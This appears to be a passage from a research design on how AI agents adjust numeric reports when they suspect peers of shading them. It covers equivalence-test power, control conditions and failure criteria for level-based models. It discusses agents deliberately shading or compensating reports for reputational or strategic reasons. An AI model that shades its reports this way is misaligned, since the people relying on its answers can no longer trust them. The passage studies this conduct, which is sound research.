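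To rule out a shift of 3 points or more, the experimenter has to show that the whole range of plausible shifts lies within 3 points of zero. A nonsignificant result is not enough, because a small experiment could miss a real effect. If the true shift is zero, the experiment needs about 96 questions for an 80% chance of meeting this standard, slightly more than it would need to detect a 3-point shift.

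Some results would show that the agent's reports change for reasons other than suspicion of shading. If random errors lower the reports as much as deliberate shading does, the agent is reacting to unreliability in general. If warnings about upward and downward shading move its reports in the same direction, it is probably reacting to the tone of the warning. If sealed reports move when only the agent's own accuracy counts, neither discounting nor compensation can explain the change, which leaves reputational shading, imitation or obedience to the prompt as possible explanations.

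The level-based models could fail even if the anticipation effect is real. A level-2 agent should expect peers who know about each other's exaggeration to report low. If a tested model reports 4.4 points high in that condition but expects its peers to report high too, it has produced the predicted number for the wrong reason. The formula would also fail if, among models that passed the reward questions and did compensate, the slope of reports against stated expectations was not near −⅔. In that case, the experimenter could still measure how much suspicion changes an answer, but would need another theory to predict it.
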